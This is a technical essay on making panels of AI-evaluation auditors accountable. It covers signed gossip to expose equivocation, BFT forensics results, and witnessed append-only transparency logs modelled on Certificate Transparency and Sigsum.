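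The list's accuracy depends on what the auditors know about one another, so each should disclose its funders, its owners, the models it uses as judges and the software it runs. If one cause could corrupt every auditor, the whole panel is a single group and fails the condition at any size. A developer that pays all seven auditors and can cut off their access may be such a cause. Adding an eighth auditor on the same terms would not help, but having a regulator pay the auditors and guarantee their access could break up the group.

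## Signed gossip: how a contradiction becomes proof, and what it cannot expose

When a shared funder or a bribe corrupts more auditors than the panel planned for, the panel may publish two contradictory records. Its members can still find out who caused the contradiction if they sign their statements and forward every signed statement they receive. Computer scientists call the forwarding "gossip".

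### How two statements become a proof

Suppose D signs "audit 12, record 1, D's result: crosses" and sends it to A. D also signs "audit 12, record 1, D's result: does not cross" and sends that to B. The audit number, the record number and D's name identify a slot in which D may make only one statement. A and B forward their copies to each other, so each holds both statements. Either can send the pair to a regulator, who checks both signatures with D's public key and sees that the results differ. The regulator does not have to trust A or B, or know when any message arrived.

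Neither statement looks wrong on its own. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) describes conflicting messages as ones that an honest participant could have sent separately but never together, and calls a signed pair a proof of fraud. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) defines a proof of guilt more broadly, as any set of messages that could not exist if the accused had followed the procedure. What counts as proof therefore depends on the panel's rules, and if they don't forbid a second statement in the same slot, D has not broken them by making one.

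| What A and B received from D | What a regulator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Two unsigned emails with different results | D, A or B is lying |
| Two signed results without record numbers | D may have corrected a mistake |
| Signed results numbered 1 and 2 | D issued a correction |
| Signed results numbered 1, for different test versions | D reported on two tests |
| Signed results numbered 1, for the same audit and test | D's key signed two conflicting statements |

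With unsigned emails, D can deny having written B's copy, and B can't prove otherwise. Replacing the signature with an authentication code doesn't help, because the sender calculates the code with a secret that it shares with the recipient. B knows that D must have written the message, since B didn't, but can't prove this to an outsider because B could have calculated the same code. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version of PBFT, a well-known agreement procedure, that uses such codes for its votes. It proves that nobody can identify a culprit in that version, even with the records of every honest participant.

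Dates can't replace record numbers, because D chooses the dates and could pass off B's copy as a later correction. Even with record numbers, D could send statement 1 to A and only statement 2, with the opposite result, to B. This breaks no rule, but A receives the correction through gossip. The panel can also require statement 2 to include the hash of statement 1, so that B notices statement 1 is missing.

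*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes an early general system of this kind. Each computer logs everything it sends and receives, and attaches a signed hash of the log to each message. Other computers collect these hashes, so if D keeps one log for A and another for B, the hashes will not match any single log. PeerReview also feeds each log into a reference copy of the software to check that the computer responded correctly. This second check works only if the same input always produces the same output, so a panel cannot use it to check whether D ran a good audit.

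### When the two statements meet

Gossip exposes D only if both versions reach honest parties, a chain of honest parties connects them, and their messages get through. If D tells A "crosses" and tells only its accomplice C "does not cross", C will not forward its copy. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such hidden faults unimportant as long as they affect no honest participant. But C may later show its copy to a customer, and exposure then depends on whether the customer is in contact with A.

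The 1982 theorem by Lamport and colleagues also shows how long signed statements take to reach all honest participants when those participants stay connected through one another. Let d be the largest number of steps needed to get from one honest participant to another through honest participants only. With at most m traitors, the signed procedure SM(m + d − 1) gives all honest participants the same order. Honest participants relay each signed order, so it reaches all of them within d steps of the first honest participant to receive it. If broken or missing connections split the honest participants into separate groups, the members of each group still agree, but two groups may follow opposite orders.

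The same reasoning applies to gossip. If A and B can communicate only through D, D can prevent them from comparing their copies indefinitely. One direct link between A and B is enough to expose the contradiction. On a fully connected panel, this takes one message time after both versions have arrived, which could be up to a day by slow messages or a few seconds on a video call. In a sparser network, all honest parties have both versions after at most d message times.

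Random gossip is slower but suits large groups of readers who don't all know one another. Suppose D gives one version to one reader and the other version to another, and each of 1,000 readers forwards what they hold to one randomly chosen reader per day. At first, the number of readers with each version roughly doubles every day. After five days, about 31 readers hold each version. The chance that somebody holds both is about 62% by then, and about 98% after six days. Each version takes about 17 days to reach everybody. If half the readers throw away what they receive, exposure takes about ten days instead of six.

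### Exposure before or after the release

Proof of equivocation does not depend on messages arriving by a deadline. If lawyers hold up the messages between A and B for three months, D's two statements will still be valid evidence when one auditor has both. But by then the developer may have released the model. In the earlier example with slow lawyers, gossip would have exposed C only on Friday, two days after readers received the contradictory records.

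To prevent the damage, the auditors must gossip before they sign the record. Abraham and colleagues build this into their procedure for groups with a reliable deadline. When a participant receives the coordinator's signed proposal, it forwards it to everyone and asks to commit to it. If a different proposal signed by the coordinator arrives before the round ends, the participant does not commit. SM(f) has similar forwarding rounds, so a panel that completes them has already gossiped about the individual results.

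Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden add a longer wait after the decision. A participant treats a decision as provisional until twice the longest delay it expects during an attack has passed. If that delay is one week, A's certificate reaches every honest auditor within a week. If one of them already holds a conflicting certificate, A hears of it within another week. A panel could therefore withhold its signed record from readers for two weeks, or a regulator could forbid the model's release until two weeks after publication.

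The wait prevents harm only if the estimate of the message delay is right. If a developer can hold up messages for three weeks, a two-week wait will not expose the contradiction in time. For a model that might be dangerous, waiting two weeks still seems reasonable, especially if the auditors use the time to read one another's transcripts.

### What gossip misses

An auditor that tells everyone the same lie signs only one statement, so gossip reveals no contradiction. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its messages are consistent, and only another station or a satellite image can show that they are false. On a panel, another auditor can expose such a lie by repeating part of D's test. Gossip also cannot reveal that an auditor ran a test several times and signed only the most convenient run.

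A withheld message leaves no signature to compare. Suppose D sends its messages to B and C but not to A. A complains, and D replies that it sent everything and A is lying. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the others cannot settle this dispute, because the evidence is the same whether D never sent the messages or A pretends not to have received them. If D is the only faulty auditor, it can ignore up to f honest colleagues without giving the rest any way to identify it. On a panel of four with f = 1, D can therefore ignore A without being identified, but not both A and B, because both complaints could be false only if two auditors were faulty.

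Late messages undermine this reasoning. In experiments with 2% of messages lost, Cheng and colleagues found that a rule requiring f + 1 accusers would lead to false accusations against 91.2% of honest participants. Requiring accusations from more than half the group reduced the share to 0.002%.

Proving who stalled a procedure also requires stricter conditions than proving who caused a contradiction. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) shows that a procedure that stays safe without a reliable deadline can guarantee proof against those who stall it only if fewer than half the participants are faulty and messages are unreliable less than half the time. Suitably designed procedures can identify those who cause a contradiction even if all but two participants are faulty.

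PeerReview therefore distinguishes exposing a participant, which requires proof, from suspecting it, which requires only an unanswered message. The suspicion ends when the participant answers. A panel can do the same. If D ignores A, A sends its request to B and C, and they pass it to D. If D answers them, they forward the answer to A, and the audit can continue. Otherwise all three can sign a statement that D had not replied by a certain date, which is true whether D is hostile or has lost its internet connection.

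A stolen key can make an honest auditor look guilty of equivocation. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes signed records for finding out which AI agent or person caused an accident, and it assumes that keys are never stolen, so that every signature reflects its owner's conduct. Auditors can't safely assume this. Two conflicting statements signed with D's key prove only that somebody used it twice, so the panel should stop accepting the key at once and then investigate who used it. D may falsely claim that the key was stolen.

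Du and Chen also assume that participants influence one another only through recorded messages. If the developer persuades D by phone to report a lower score, D's signed messages will contain no trace of the call.

Honest auditors can also contradict themselves by accident. An employee might sign "crosses", find a bug an hour later, and sign the corrected result without changing the record number. Writing "83" in one copy and "83.0" in another would also produce two different texts. Software that blocks a second signature under the same record number prevents such accidents, and a standard format for scores makes the texts easier to compare. If two conflicting signed records appear anyway, the panel should look at what changed before it accuses anyone of fraud.

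Finally, readers may never compare their certificates. A dishonest auditor could help the developer give one certificate to a regulator and a contradictory one to a customer. If neither reader contacts the other or the panel, the contradiction goes undetected, even though both readers are honest.

### Gossip about confidential reports

Auditors may not want full reports to circulate, because the reports can contain secret tasks or methods of attack. They can gossip commitments instead. Each commitment is a hash of the report and some random characters, signed together with the audit and record numbers. If A and B hold different hashes from D for the same audit and record numbers, a regulator can verify, without seeing either report, that D signed two versions.

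The hashes do not show what D changed, which might be the verdict or a spelling mistake. To find out, somebody has to open both commitments by giving the regulator each report and its random characters, so that it can recalculate the hashes. D may refuse, so A and B should keep the complete files they received from D. If the reports are too sensitive to share with the other auditors, D can deposit its file with the regulator before they accept the hash.

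Sheng and colleagues found a similar drawback in HotStuff, another agreement procedure. In one version, each vote includes in plain text the earlier round it relies on, and one honest participant's records are enough to identify the culprits. Another version replaces this information with a hash. The investigator may then need records from f + 1 honest participants, because those who have the vote may not have the document behind the hash. LibraBFT, a related procedure for a cryptocurrency, also uses hashes, but participants must receive the full document before voting, so one honest participant's records are again enough.

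Opening a whole report to settle a dispute over one score would also reveal the tasks, and the auditors might have to write new ones for the next audit. D can avoid this by hashing each field separately and signing the list of hashes. A can then reveal only the score and its random characters, and the regulator can check them against the list. PeerReview offers a similar option for large files, so the evidence needs to include only the relevant parts. More simply, D can leave the model, test version and verdict in plain text and hash only the confidential attachments, unless the verdict must also stay secret until publication.

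### Two certificates for one record

Readers can compare finished certificates in the same way. Suppose a panel of four requires three signatures, and two contradictory certificates appear under number 1. At least two auditors must have signed both, so a reader who has both certificates can name at least two culprits without more evidence.

A panel that relies on a deadline to use fewer auditors can prove less about who was faulty. Suppose five auditors require three signatures. A, B and C sign "crosses", while C, D and E sign "does not cross". Only C signed both, so the signatures prove only C faulty. If messages were delivered by the deadline, at least three auditors must have been faulty, because the procedure tolerates two. D and E may have ignored A and B and then claimed to have heard nothing from them, or the reverse, and the records would look the same. If messages were late, C may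 have been the only faulty auditor.

No better procedure can solve this problem. Sheng and colleagues prove that if a group of 2f + 1 members relies on a deadline to withstand f faults, it cannot guarantee that it can prove more than one member guilty, even if an investigator sees everyone's records. Adding a fourth auditor to a panel of three therefore also helps because, if the larger panel requires three signatures, a contradiction exposes at least two liars instead of one.

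Auditors who keep their shared record in ordinary database software may be even more exposed, because many such systems are built to handle computers that crash but not ones that send false messages. A single dishonest member can then make the copies differ. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds signatures to systems of this type so that an outside examiner can prove at least one member's guilt. In tests, Raft, a widely used procedure, kept 87.8% of its peak speed with this method, a slowdown that a panel updating its record a few times a month would not notice.

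### Why several rounds need more evidence

In a procedure with several rounds, an honest auditor may sign opposite verdicts in different rounds, so doing so does not prove guilt. PBFT, for example, has auditors lock a verdict when they commit to it, but lets them vote for the other one in a later round if enough colleagues report not having locked the first.

Sheng and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this rule. With four auditors, of whom C and D are faulty, it works like this:

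1. In round 1, A, C and D lock "crosses" and sign commitments to it. A sees three signatures and decides "crosses". B receives nothing.
2. At the start of round 2, the coordinator asks for signed reports of any locks. B truthfully reports that it has none. C and D falsely report the same.
3. The coordinator attaches these three reports to a proposal for "does not cross". B, C and D sign commitments to it, and B decides "does not cross".

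If A also receives the proposal in round 2, the rules allow it to sign, because three colleagues have reported that they have no lock. A search for auditors who signed both verdicts would then find A as well as C and D. C and D broke the rules by signing a commitment to "crosses" in round 1 and then denying that they had a lock. Nobody can prove this unless someone kept the lock reports from round 2. One honest auditor's copy is enough, so each auditor should save every signed message, not just the final certificate.

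Sheng and colleagues examined how much such evidence different procedures leave. Each procedure in the table has 3f + 1 participants and works correctly when up to f of them are faulty. The results apply when more than f but no more than 2f are faulty and two honest participants have decided differently.

| Procedure | Culprits that an investigator can prove | Honest participants whose records are enough |
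|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | f + 1 | 1 |
| PBFT with authentication codes | None | – |
| HotStuff, votes name the earlier round | f + 1 | 1 |
| HotStuff, votes contain only a hash | f + 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, votes contain neither | At most 1 | – |
| Algorand | None | – |

In most of these procedures, an investigator can prove the guilt of either nobody or f + 1 participants (two on a panel of four). The three versions of HotStuff are equally safe in normal use and differ only in a small piece of information in each vote. A panel could easily omit that information from its standard form and not notice until a dispute arises. In Algorand, an investigator cannot prove anyone's guilt, because participants may move on if they have heard nothing by a deadline, so liars can claim that messages never arrived.

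A small flaw in the rules can also make an honest participant look guilty. Sheng and colleagues found that under HotStuff's original voting rule, a participant who follows the protocol can produce two votes that their method would treat as proof of guilt, so they had to add another check before voting. Before a panel attaches penalties to its evidence, it should test whether its rules could lead an honest auditor to sign a forbidden pair.

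According to *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023), an earlier procedure called Polygraph introduced accountable consensus, which has two requirements. The group must reach agreement if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. If two honest members decide differently, every honest member must eventually identify at least a third of the group as faulty. Sheng and colleagues relax the second requirement by letting an investigator collect the evidence of fault from other honest participants.

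### What a panel can do with the proof

Once auditors have proof against a colleague, they still need to decide how to continue. Auditor A may have proof against B and D, while C has so far seen only the evidence against D. If each removes the culprits it knows about, A and C will count votes differently. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore have the participants agree on one list of culprits before they restart. A coordinator proposes a list with the evidence. Only participants who are not on the list may vote, and more than half of them must support it. The participants also agree on which earlier decisions to keep, including every decision that an honest member already regards as final.

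Removing the culprits lets the group survive more faults than it was designed for. Suppose a procedure withstands fewer than a third of its participants being faulty. A contradiction exposes at least a third of the group, and the remaining two thirds can then withstand faults in up to a third of their own number. The total is

1/3 + (1/3 × 2/3) = 5/9.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that liars can cause at most one contradiction if they make up less than five ninths of the group, and at most two if they make up less than two thirds. Both limits require messages to arrive within a known, possibly long, time during the recovery. For example, a panel of seven auditors that requires five signatures might include four liars. A contradiction exposes at least three of them. If exactly three are removed, the remaining panel of four has one liar, which it can withstand by requiring three signatures.

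A panel can act on a contradiction before any record is finished. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's protocol excludes a participant as soon as somebody holds two conflicting messages from it, and continues the same run. If A, B and C expose D, the fourth auditor, during their exchange, they can enter "no report" for D and still collect the three signatures they need. They can attach D's two conflicting messages to the record so that readers can see why its result is missing.

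The panel should decide in advance what happens to certificates that D has already signed. If exposure automatically cancelled D's signature, D could invalidate a true record. For example, if A, B and D have certified "crosses" and the developer wants the record to disappear, D could deliberately sign a contradictory statement. The certificate would then have only two valid signatures, one fewer than publication requires. The panel can prevent this by also collecting C's signature, so that A, B and C still support the record after D's removal.

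The contracts can also set penalties. Blockchains often confiscate a deposit from a participant that has signed conflicting messages, and auditors could pay similar deposits before testing begins. But the panel should not take D's deposit as soon as two conflicting statements appear, because a careless employee or someone who stole its key may have signed them. The panel can suspend D's key immediately, publish the statements, and give D a fixed time to explain them before a regulator or arbitrator decides on the penalty.

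## Public logs and witnesses: giving every reader the same record

Deposits and suspensions can deter auditors from signing contradictory records, but the auditors don't control which record a reader sees. Suppose honest auditors A, B, C and D certify in record 1 of audit 12 that model M does not cross the danger threshold. Two weeks later they find a bug in their scoring program and certify in record 2 that it does. The developer sends record 2 to the regulator but leaves record 1 on its website for customers. Every signature is genuine and no auditor has equivocated, but a customer who checks all the signatures on record 1 still can't tell that record 2 exists.

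If more than f auditors are dishonest, the developer may hold two contradictory certificates with the same number and show them to different readers. Publishing the record on each auditor's website, as METR does with its summaries, would not reliably prevent this, because readers would have to visit every site and a web server can send different pages to different visitors. Readers need one public list of records that looks the same to everybody and that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.

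### How an append-only log works

An append-only log is a list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Suppose a hosting company runs a log of evaluation records and has received four, R1 to R4. It publishes them as follows:

1. It hashes each record, which gives the hashes h1 to h4.
2. It joins h1 and h2 and hashes the result to get h12. In the same way, it gets h34 from h3 and h4.
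3. It joins h12 and h34 and hashes the result to get h1234, the root hash.
4. It signs a short statement that contains the number of entries, the time and the root hash. This statement is the signed tree head.

The hashes form a hash tree, or Merkle tree. If somebody changes one digit in R1, then h1, h12 and the root hash all change, and the root no longer matches the one the operator signed.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For R3, the operator sends the reader h4 and h12. The reader hashes R3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root hash. The proof grows slowly as the log grows, so a reader needs about 20 hashes to check that one record is in a log of a million.

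A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still begins with all the entries of the older one. Suppose the reader saved the tree head when the log had two entries and the root hash was h12. The operator now sends h34. The reader combines h12 with h34 and gets the new root, h1234, so the first two records have not changed. If the saved tree head covered three entries instead, its root was the hash of h12 and h3 joined together. The operator then sends h12, h3 and h4, and the reader can use them to recalculate both the old root and the new one.

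### One log, two versions

Neither proof shows that other readers have the same tree. Suppose the developer bribes the operator to hide the correction to audit 12 from customers. After the second entry, the operator continues the log in two different ways.

| Entry | Version for regulators | Version for customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit 12, record 1: M does not cross | Audit 12, record 1: M does not cross |
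| 2 | Audit 13, record 1: N does not cross | Audit 13, record 1: N does not cross |
| 3 | Audit 12, record 2: M crosses | Audit 14, record 1: P crosses |
| 4 | Audit 14, record 1: P crosses | Audit 15, record 1: Q does not cross |

A customer who asks for proof that the first record is in the log gets h2 and the customers' version of h34, and the calculation gives the root hash that the operator signed for customers. A customer who saved the tree head for two entries also gets a valid consistency proof. Even a customer who downloads all four entries and rebuilds the tree finds nothing wrong, and the regulators' checks also pass.

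An operator creates a split view when it shows different readers different logs. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Think Global, Act Local* that an operator can always do this if readers talk only to the operator, because it can keep a separate log for each reader and answer every request about that log honestly. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft standard for public logs of website certificates, states that readers must therefore trust the operator, and leaves remedies outside its scope.

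The two tree heads for four entries have different root hashes and the same operator's signature, so together they prove equivocation, but somebody has to hold both. The operator can also avoid a contradiction by leaving customers with the old tree head for two entries, which is a genuine earlier version of the regulators' log. Customers can guard against this by rejecting any tree head more than, say, a day old.

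### Gossip among web browsers

Certificate Transparency is the largest test of such logs so far. A browser recognises a website by its certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a particular key belongs to that site. *Consistency-or-Die*, by Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, describes how an attacker broke into one authority, DigiNotar, and issued over 500 fake certificates, which were used to spy on Iranian citizens. Chrome and Safari now require authorities to log their certificates publicly so that website owners can look for fakes. But an attacker who also controls a log can show the fake certificate only to the victim, so the website's owner will never find it.

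*Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) proposed that browsers compare tree heads through the websites they visit. A browser attaches its latest tree head to an ordinary encrypted request, and the website stores it and sends one back. When the two tree heads cover different numbers of entries, the recipient asks the log for a consistency proof. If the proof is valid, the recipient can discard the smaller tree head, because the larger one will reveal any contradiction the smaller one would have. Browsers don't exchange the logs' receipts for individual certificates, because each receipt would reveal a site the user had visited.

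Browsers hardly adopted gossip. Five years later, Meiklejohn and colleagues quoted a finding of "next to no deployment in the wild" for any such protocol. They blamed designs that required major changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication among many participants, or a blockchain.

The expected benefits were also modest. According to Brorsson and colleagues, Chuat and colleagues simulated a network in which 0.1% of participants gossiped, and after 24 hours 11% of users held a tree head signed in that time. A later analysis by Oxford and colleagues assumed that everyone gossiped. After 20 rounds all users had the latest tree head, but the chance of detecting a split view was only 40%.

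Gossip also needs a channel that the publisher doesn't control. Apple's iMessage uses gossip to check that users see the same list of encryption keys, but the messages travel through Apple. Brorsson and colleagues argue that Apple could replace a victim's keys and then alter the gossip too. Readers of evaluation records would have the same problem if they compared tree heads in a forum on the developer's website.

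A few specialised monitors now do most of the comparing for the web. They download the logs, recalculate the root hashes and collect tree heads. Google runs one for Chrome that checks the logs' consistency almost in real time, and its engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). A monitor can expose a split view only if both versions reach it, so it may miss a version that an attacker shows to a single victim.

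### Three split views, all by accident

Monitors have nevertheless caught logs that signed conflicting tree heads. Brorsson and colleagues cite three cases, each caused by a technical mistake.

| Log | Date | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izenpe | Announced May 2016 | The log showed two conflicting versions at different times | The operator used one key for both a test log and the real one |
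| Venafi | February 2017 | The log served a wrong tree head to nine monitors for about two minutes | After a cloud outage, the server restored an old backup |
| TrustAsia | November 2020 | The log signed tree heads for 228,935 and 454,600 entries within a second | The operator wrongly connected a test machine to the real system |

Chrome stopped accepting Izenpe's log for new certificates even though the problem had an innocent cause (Sleevi, 2016, *Upcoming CT Log Removal*). In the TrustAsia case, a monitor run by Andrew Ayer showed that the smaller tree head didn't match the log's real history. The operator investigated and reported in Ayer's thread, *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (2020), that a stress test had sent some real entries to a test database. In *Retiring TrustAsia Log2020 and Log2021*, O'Brien (2020) announced that the two logs would be retired and expected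 little disruption because neither was fully in use yet.

*Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017) started a discussion about whether a log should be removed for an honest mistake. Google's Ben Laurie opposed removing the log if Venafi could show that it had lost no certificates. Ayer replied that the wrong tree head would circulate forever and every monitor that received it would raise an alarm. The community could build a system for revoking tree heads, but he thought operators should just avoid signing wrong ones. Chrome removed the log about three weeks later, on 28 March 2017.

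An audit panel can easily make Izenpe's mistake. If the auditors do a trial run on an older model and sign the practice results with their real keys, they may later appear to have certified two conflicting records. They should create separate keys for the trial and mark its records as tests.

Even a hardware fault can ruin a log. In 2021 one bit flipped in one of the more than 65 million entries of a log called Yeti 2022, before the operator signed the tree head. The operator couldn't repair the entry, because no certificate matched the altered hash, and couldn't sign a different root for the same number of entries without contradicting the signed tree head. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) explains that websites kept working because browsers required each certificate to have receipts from two to five logs, depending on how long it was valid. A panel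 should likewise enter its record in at least two logs with different operators.

### Letting witnesses compare first

Gossip usually exposes a split view after readers have relied on it. A witness is an independent party that checks a log before readers rely on it. In CoSi, a system Syta and colleagues published in 2016, a large group of witnesses jointly signs a statement. Meiklejohn and colleagues simplified this for logs by letting each witness sign separately and letting readers decide how many signatures they need, and from whom.

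A witness does its work in a few steps:

1. The operator sends the witness its newest tree head, with a consistency proof that starts from the last tree head this witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof. If it is valid, the witness signs the new tree head and saves it for next time. Its signature is called a cosignature.
3. The operator collects cosignatures from several witnesses and attaches them to the tree head.
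4. The reader receives the record, the inclusion proof and the tree head with its cosignatures, and accepts the record if enough trusted witnesses have signed.

In the split log above, a witness that has signed the regulators' tree head for four entries will refuse to sign the customers' tree head. The operator can't produce a valid consistency proof between the two, because they differ from the third entry on. Readers don't have to contact the witnesses or one another, since everything they need for the check fits in a small file.

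Witnesses and logs now share a common format for cosignatures. Each cosignature includes a time, and by signing, the witness attests that the tree head is for the largest consistent version of the log it had seen by then. Readers can therefore reject a tree head whose cosignatures are too old, which prevents the operator from hiding a correction by showing them an earlier version. The operator may add extra lines to a tree head, but witnesses don't vouch for what those lines mean, so a panel should record its verdict in a log entry instead.

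### Fifteen witnesses and a threshold of eight

An operator can still create a split view if it shows each version to enough witnesses. In January 2025, the developers of Sigsum, free software for logging signed checksums (hashes), discussed a case with 15 witnesses. Dahlberg (2025) suggested that readers require cosignatures from a majority of them, which is eight. Niels Möller pointed out that a dishonest operator would then need to corrupt only one witness to create a split view.

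The operator shows one version of the log to seven honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining seven. Each honest witness signs the only version it has seen. The dishonest witness signs both, so each version has eight valid cosignatures.

A threshold of nine prevents this, because each version would still have only eight. With two dishonest witnesses, the 13 honest ones can split into groups of seven and six, which gives one version nine cosignatures and the other eight. The attack succeeds only with a third dishonest witness, when the 12 honest ones split evenly. The overlap formula for auditors' signatures, 2k − n, also gives three.

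| Cosignatures required, out of 15 | Dishonest witnesses needed for two versions | Silent witnesses who still cannot block the log |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |

With a threshold of seven, the operator doesn't need a dishonest witness. Raising the threshold from eight to ten makes the attack much harder, and the log can still continue if five witnesses are offline, so ten seems a better choice for important records.

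The Sigsum developers nevertheless considered a threshold of eight a reasonable starting point, because the 15 witnesses were identical devices. The easiest way to attack them was probably through a software update, which could corrupt all 15 as easily as one. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world keep these devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, but that a single team, TrustFabric, operates the network. The article calls for more independent operators. Raising the threshold can't protect readers from a fault that all the witnesses share, and neither can enlarging the panel.

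Brorsson and colleagues object more generally to fixed witnesses because a government could corrupt most of a small, publicly known group. For messaging apps, they propose choosing witnesses secretly and at random from among the users in each period. This works only if fewer than a third of the active users are malicious. In an app with a billion users, of whom 60% are honest, 20% malicious and 20% silent, each user's phone would have to check between about 4,400 and 42,000 signatures, depending on how small the risk of failure has to be. A log of evaluation records has far fewer readers, most of whom have no registered keys, so it will probably have to rely on named witnesses.

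### Witness networks in 2026

Witnesses are available to new logs, but much of the network is still being tested. According to its page on transparency.dev, TrustFabric was running staging witnesses, used for trials before full operation, in spring 2026 and preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness, a staging witness and a production witness then under construction. The staging witness handled 50,000 logs in a load test, so capacity is unlikely to be a problem for a log of AI audits. Geomys offers another staging witness, but *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users may well encounter bugs.

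Sigsum has a policy for production use that lists the logs and witnesses a reader should trust. It includes two logs and three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent. A reader who wanted protection against pressure on that parent would have to count the three witnesses as one. The project plans to add more independent witnesses in later policies. A policy's name and contents don't change once it is published, so a proof that is valid under it today will stay valid.

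Website certificates may eventually depend on witnesses too. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a Chrome programme for certificates that can withstand quantum computers. Quantum-safe signatures are much larger, and an IETF working group is looking for ways to reduce the burden on certificates that need public logging. A 2025 presentation on transparency.dev describes one design, in which the certificate authority logs a certificate before issuing it and collects cosignatures from witnesses or from mirrors, which keep copies of the log. The browser then receives an inclusion proof and the cosignatures in place of the usual signature. If browsers adopt this design, many more organisations will have a reason to run reliable witnesses.

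### Who could witness evaluation records

Running a witness requires no knowledge of AI, because a witness checks only hashes and signatures. Safety institutes in several countries, universities, consumer organisations and newspapers could each run one. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that certificate log operators could witness one another's logs. Audit organisations that each keep a log could do the same.

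The auditors on the panel are a poor choice of witnesses for their own record. If a developer has bribed enough of them to obtain two contradictory certificates, it already controls their votes as witnesses. With seven outside witnesses and a threshold of five, a split view would require three dishonest witnesses as well as a dishonest operator, and publication could continue with two witnesses offline. The witnesses should also have different funders, software and countries, for the same reasons that the auditors should.

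Witnesses certify that readers see the same list, but not that its contents are true. transparency.dev gives the example of a log of firmware (a device's basic software), where witnesses can't tell whether an entry is legitimate. If four auditors certify a false verdict because they share a faulty AI judge, the witnesses will still sign the tree head.

A witnessed log makes some lies easier to find. If readers accept only logged records, a dishonest panel that wants to use two contradictory certificates must enter both in the log, where anyone can compare them. A thief who signs a record with C's stolen key must log it too, and C can discover the theft by searching the log for statements it never made. Sigsum has monitors for this purpose, which alert key owners to new signatures. Each auditor should run one, because only that auditor can be sure which statements it really signed.

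Witnesses can't force an operator to accept a record. In Certificate Transparency, the operator answers each submission with a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. If the operator breaks that promise, the signed promise is evidence against the operator. A panel could ask for such a promise and submit the record to a second log if it doesn't get one.

### Corrections and confidential results

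The panel can't edit a record once it is in the log. To correct audit 12, the panel adds record 2 as a new entry, with the hash of record 1 and the reason for the change. The old record stays visible, so readers can see what the panel first certified and when the panel corrected it.

An inclusion proof shows that record 1 is in the log, but it doesn't show whether the log also contains record 2, which corrects it. In a log ordered by arrival, a reader has to check every later entry to rule out a correction. That would be slow for a log with millions of certificates, but a log of AI audits might gain a few hundred entries a year, which any reader could download in seconds. A regulator's website could also run the search for readers who only want the latest record.

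The panel can log a commitment to a confidential report, as in gossip, and give the report itself only to the regulator. The regulator can check that the report matches the logged hash, and customers can check that they have the same hash as the regulator. Dangerous details shouldn't be in the log even encrypted, because the operator can't delete an entry later if someone obtains the key. If the log contains only the hash, the panel can still delete the file.

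The panel should log the hash of its signed test plan before testing begins, so readers can see that the plan came before the results. The panel can also log the start of each audit under a code name. If a developer then cancels an audit because the early scores look bad, readers will see a start entry with no matching result and can ask why.

### Logs for AI evidence

Logs of this kind for AI audits are still only proposals. Beresford's registry of enclave-certified audits would let customers look up the model they are using, and Du and Chen's signed records would help trace the cause of an accident involving AI agents. METR, the government institutes and the companies that write system cards appear to publish their results as ordinary documents, without entering them in a witnessed log. The commercial evaluation services that Ansari examined don't sign their results.

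General software for logs and witnesses already exists, so what's missing is mostly agreement about what to log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds a transparency log to a small online service in fewer than 500 lines of code. The ArmoredWitness network is open to logs with any kind of content, so an audit log would not need its own witnesses.

A panel could start by using existing Sigsum logs instead of running its own. The encryption program age already uses Sigsum for its releases, so users can check that the developers' signature on a download is publicly logged. Four auditors could each sign the hash of their final record, submit it to Sigsum and attach the proofs to the published file. Sigsum logs only signed checksums, so a customer could see that the auditors had signed something new but not that it was a correction to audit 12. To show that, the panel would still have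 to publish a numbered list of its records and log the hash of each new version of that list.
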